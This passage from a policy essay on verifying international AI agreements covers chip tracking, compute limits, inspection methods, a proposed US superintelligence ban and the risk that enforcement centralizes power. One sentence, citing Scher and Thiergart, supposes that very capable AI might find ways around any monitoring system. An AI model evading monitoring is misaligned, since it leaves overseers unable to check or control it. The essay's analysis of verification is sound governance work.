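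Some observers suggest negotiating outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, and most countries joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025 and 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because they feared Russia. They were reluctant adopters, content to do without landmines while the danger seemed remote. If the main military powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the members most exposed to attack could leave for the same reason.

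Narrower promises are easier to make. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had much to gain by handing that decision to AI, though neither can check whether the other keeps its word.

### Limits on training powerful models

Training a leading AI model takes a huge data center, which is hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement that would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing. Countries would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade.

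New chips should be fairly easy to track because almost all advanced ones come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and concluded that the search for hidden data centers would fail first. They estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of public records, enough for a hundred secret clusters of 10,000 chips each.

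The table combines their findings on visibility with Barnett's range, a factor of 3 to 60 per year, for how fast better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. It starts with a model that takes 100,000 chips to train and assumes that training time stays the same. Chip counts are in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| Chips in one facility | What an outsider can see | Time until the model needs only this many, at 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
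|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 100 | Nothing unusual; the facility fits in a 12-meter container | 6.3 years | 20 months |

A limit that countries can verify today may be unverifiable within a few years. A state might be able to hide even a facility with 10,000 or more chips. Restrictions on research could keep such a limit verifiable for longer, but inspectors would then have to check laboratories as well as chips, and the restrictions would be less effective if AI did the research.

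Inspectors would have more ways to detect violations inside a known data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent checks: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and spying. If each independently had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 95 percent. But a government that can compromise one check may be able to compromise others, and many of the technical checks do not exist yet.

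Software that identifies what a chip is doing works well when the operator cooperates, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a declared cluster, but the method does not cover undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that very capable AI might find ways around any monitoring system.

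A finished AI model, like a germ culture, is much easier to hide than a battleship. The best freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and a few chips can run one. A country that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent the training of such models rather than try to contain them afterwards.

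Military data centers raise Coe and Vaynman's problem directly, because the most suspicious sites are also the most secret. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. For AI, Daley considers a weaker agreement in which the United States and China would only have to declare large training runs in advance. This would reduce the risk of surprise without stopping either side, but a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

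Researchers from both countries are at least working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published three days after the Geneva talks ended, examines several verification methods and reports that some are much closer to practical use than others.

### Political uses of AI

A limit on training would do little to stop governments from using the models they already have to centralize power. Barnett's plan would allow a government to use existing AI to watch its citizens or check up on its officials. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so it is easier to hide.

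To verify a ban on such uses, foreign inspectors would need access to police records, ministries and the ruler's security service. Saddam Hussein refused to open those places, and most democracies would probably refuse too. Even with access, inspectors would struggle to tell a system used to find tax fraud from one used to find the opposition's donors.

Outsiders can see some kinds of centralization, such as a merger of a country's AI companies or the cancellation of elections. A ban on merged national projects would be easier to monitor than a ban on surveillance, though a government could still secretly direct nominally separate companies. But rulers who want more control at home would still want to centralize, even if they were sure other countries would not.

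Countries reluctant to centralize could still benefit from other agreements. Under the earlier rule for when refusal is too dangerous, anything that makes a decisive contest less likely makes it safer not to centralize. An agreement on borders or nuclear forces might therefore protect a decentralized country more than an unverifiable promise about domestic AI would. A limit on AI training would also help if it kept any country from gaining a large lead.

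### The proposed American ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

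The bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, current models can already do this. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which he thinks might attract some Republicans.

Like the tax on white phosphorus matches, the ban would treat all American companies alike, but it would not bind China. In the payoff table, the United States would abstain without knowing what its rival would do. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral. The sponsors answer that the bill would commit the United States to seeking international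 agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. These measures would help only if other countries agreed or could not build superintelligence without American technology.

In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but argues that a unilateral slowdown would not work.

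### Whether enforcement would centralize power

An agreement strict enough to stop determined cheaters needs someone with the power to find and punish them. Critics can reasonably object that this would create the kind of central authority that restraint was supposed to avoid. The American bill, for example, would create an agency to monitor advanced AI at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Baker and colleagues favor verification but warn that it could centralize information and power.

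The objection is fairly weak for agreements between countries. No world government enforced the Washington treaty. Its members watched each other, and any of them could start building again if another cheated. International inspectors have visited nuclear plants for decades without gaining any power to govern the countries they visit.

Within a country, the objection is stronger, because the government has to control its own companies. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring only large-scale computing, keeping companies' data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. These limits would be easiest to keep while dangerous models need enormous data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 chips. If 100 chips became enough for a dangerous model, regulators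 would have to watch 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and eventually perhaps people's own computers. Slowing research that reduces the number of chips needed would limit this growth in monitoring, but it would also require the government to supervise researchers.

A government might ban everyone else from building powerful AI while building it in secret. Domestic courts and legislatures may be unable to see inside a classified program, or unwilling to stop it if they think it protects the country. Foreign inspectors would have a strong motive to look for such a program, since their own countries would be in danger if they missed it.
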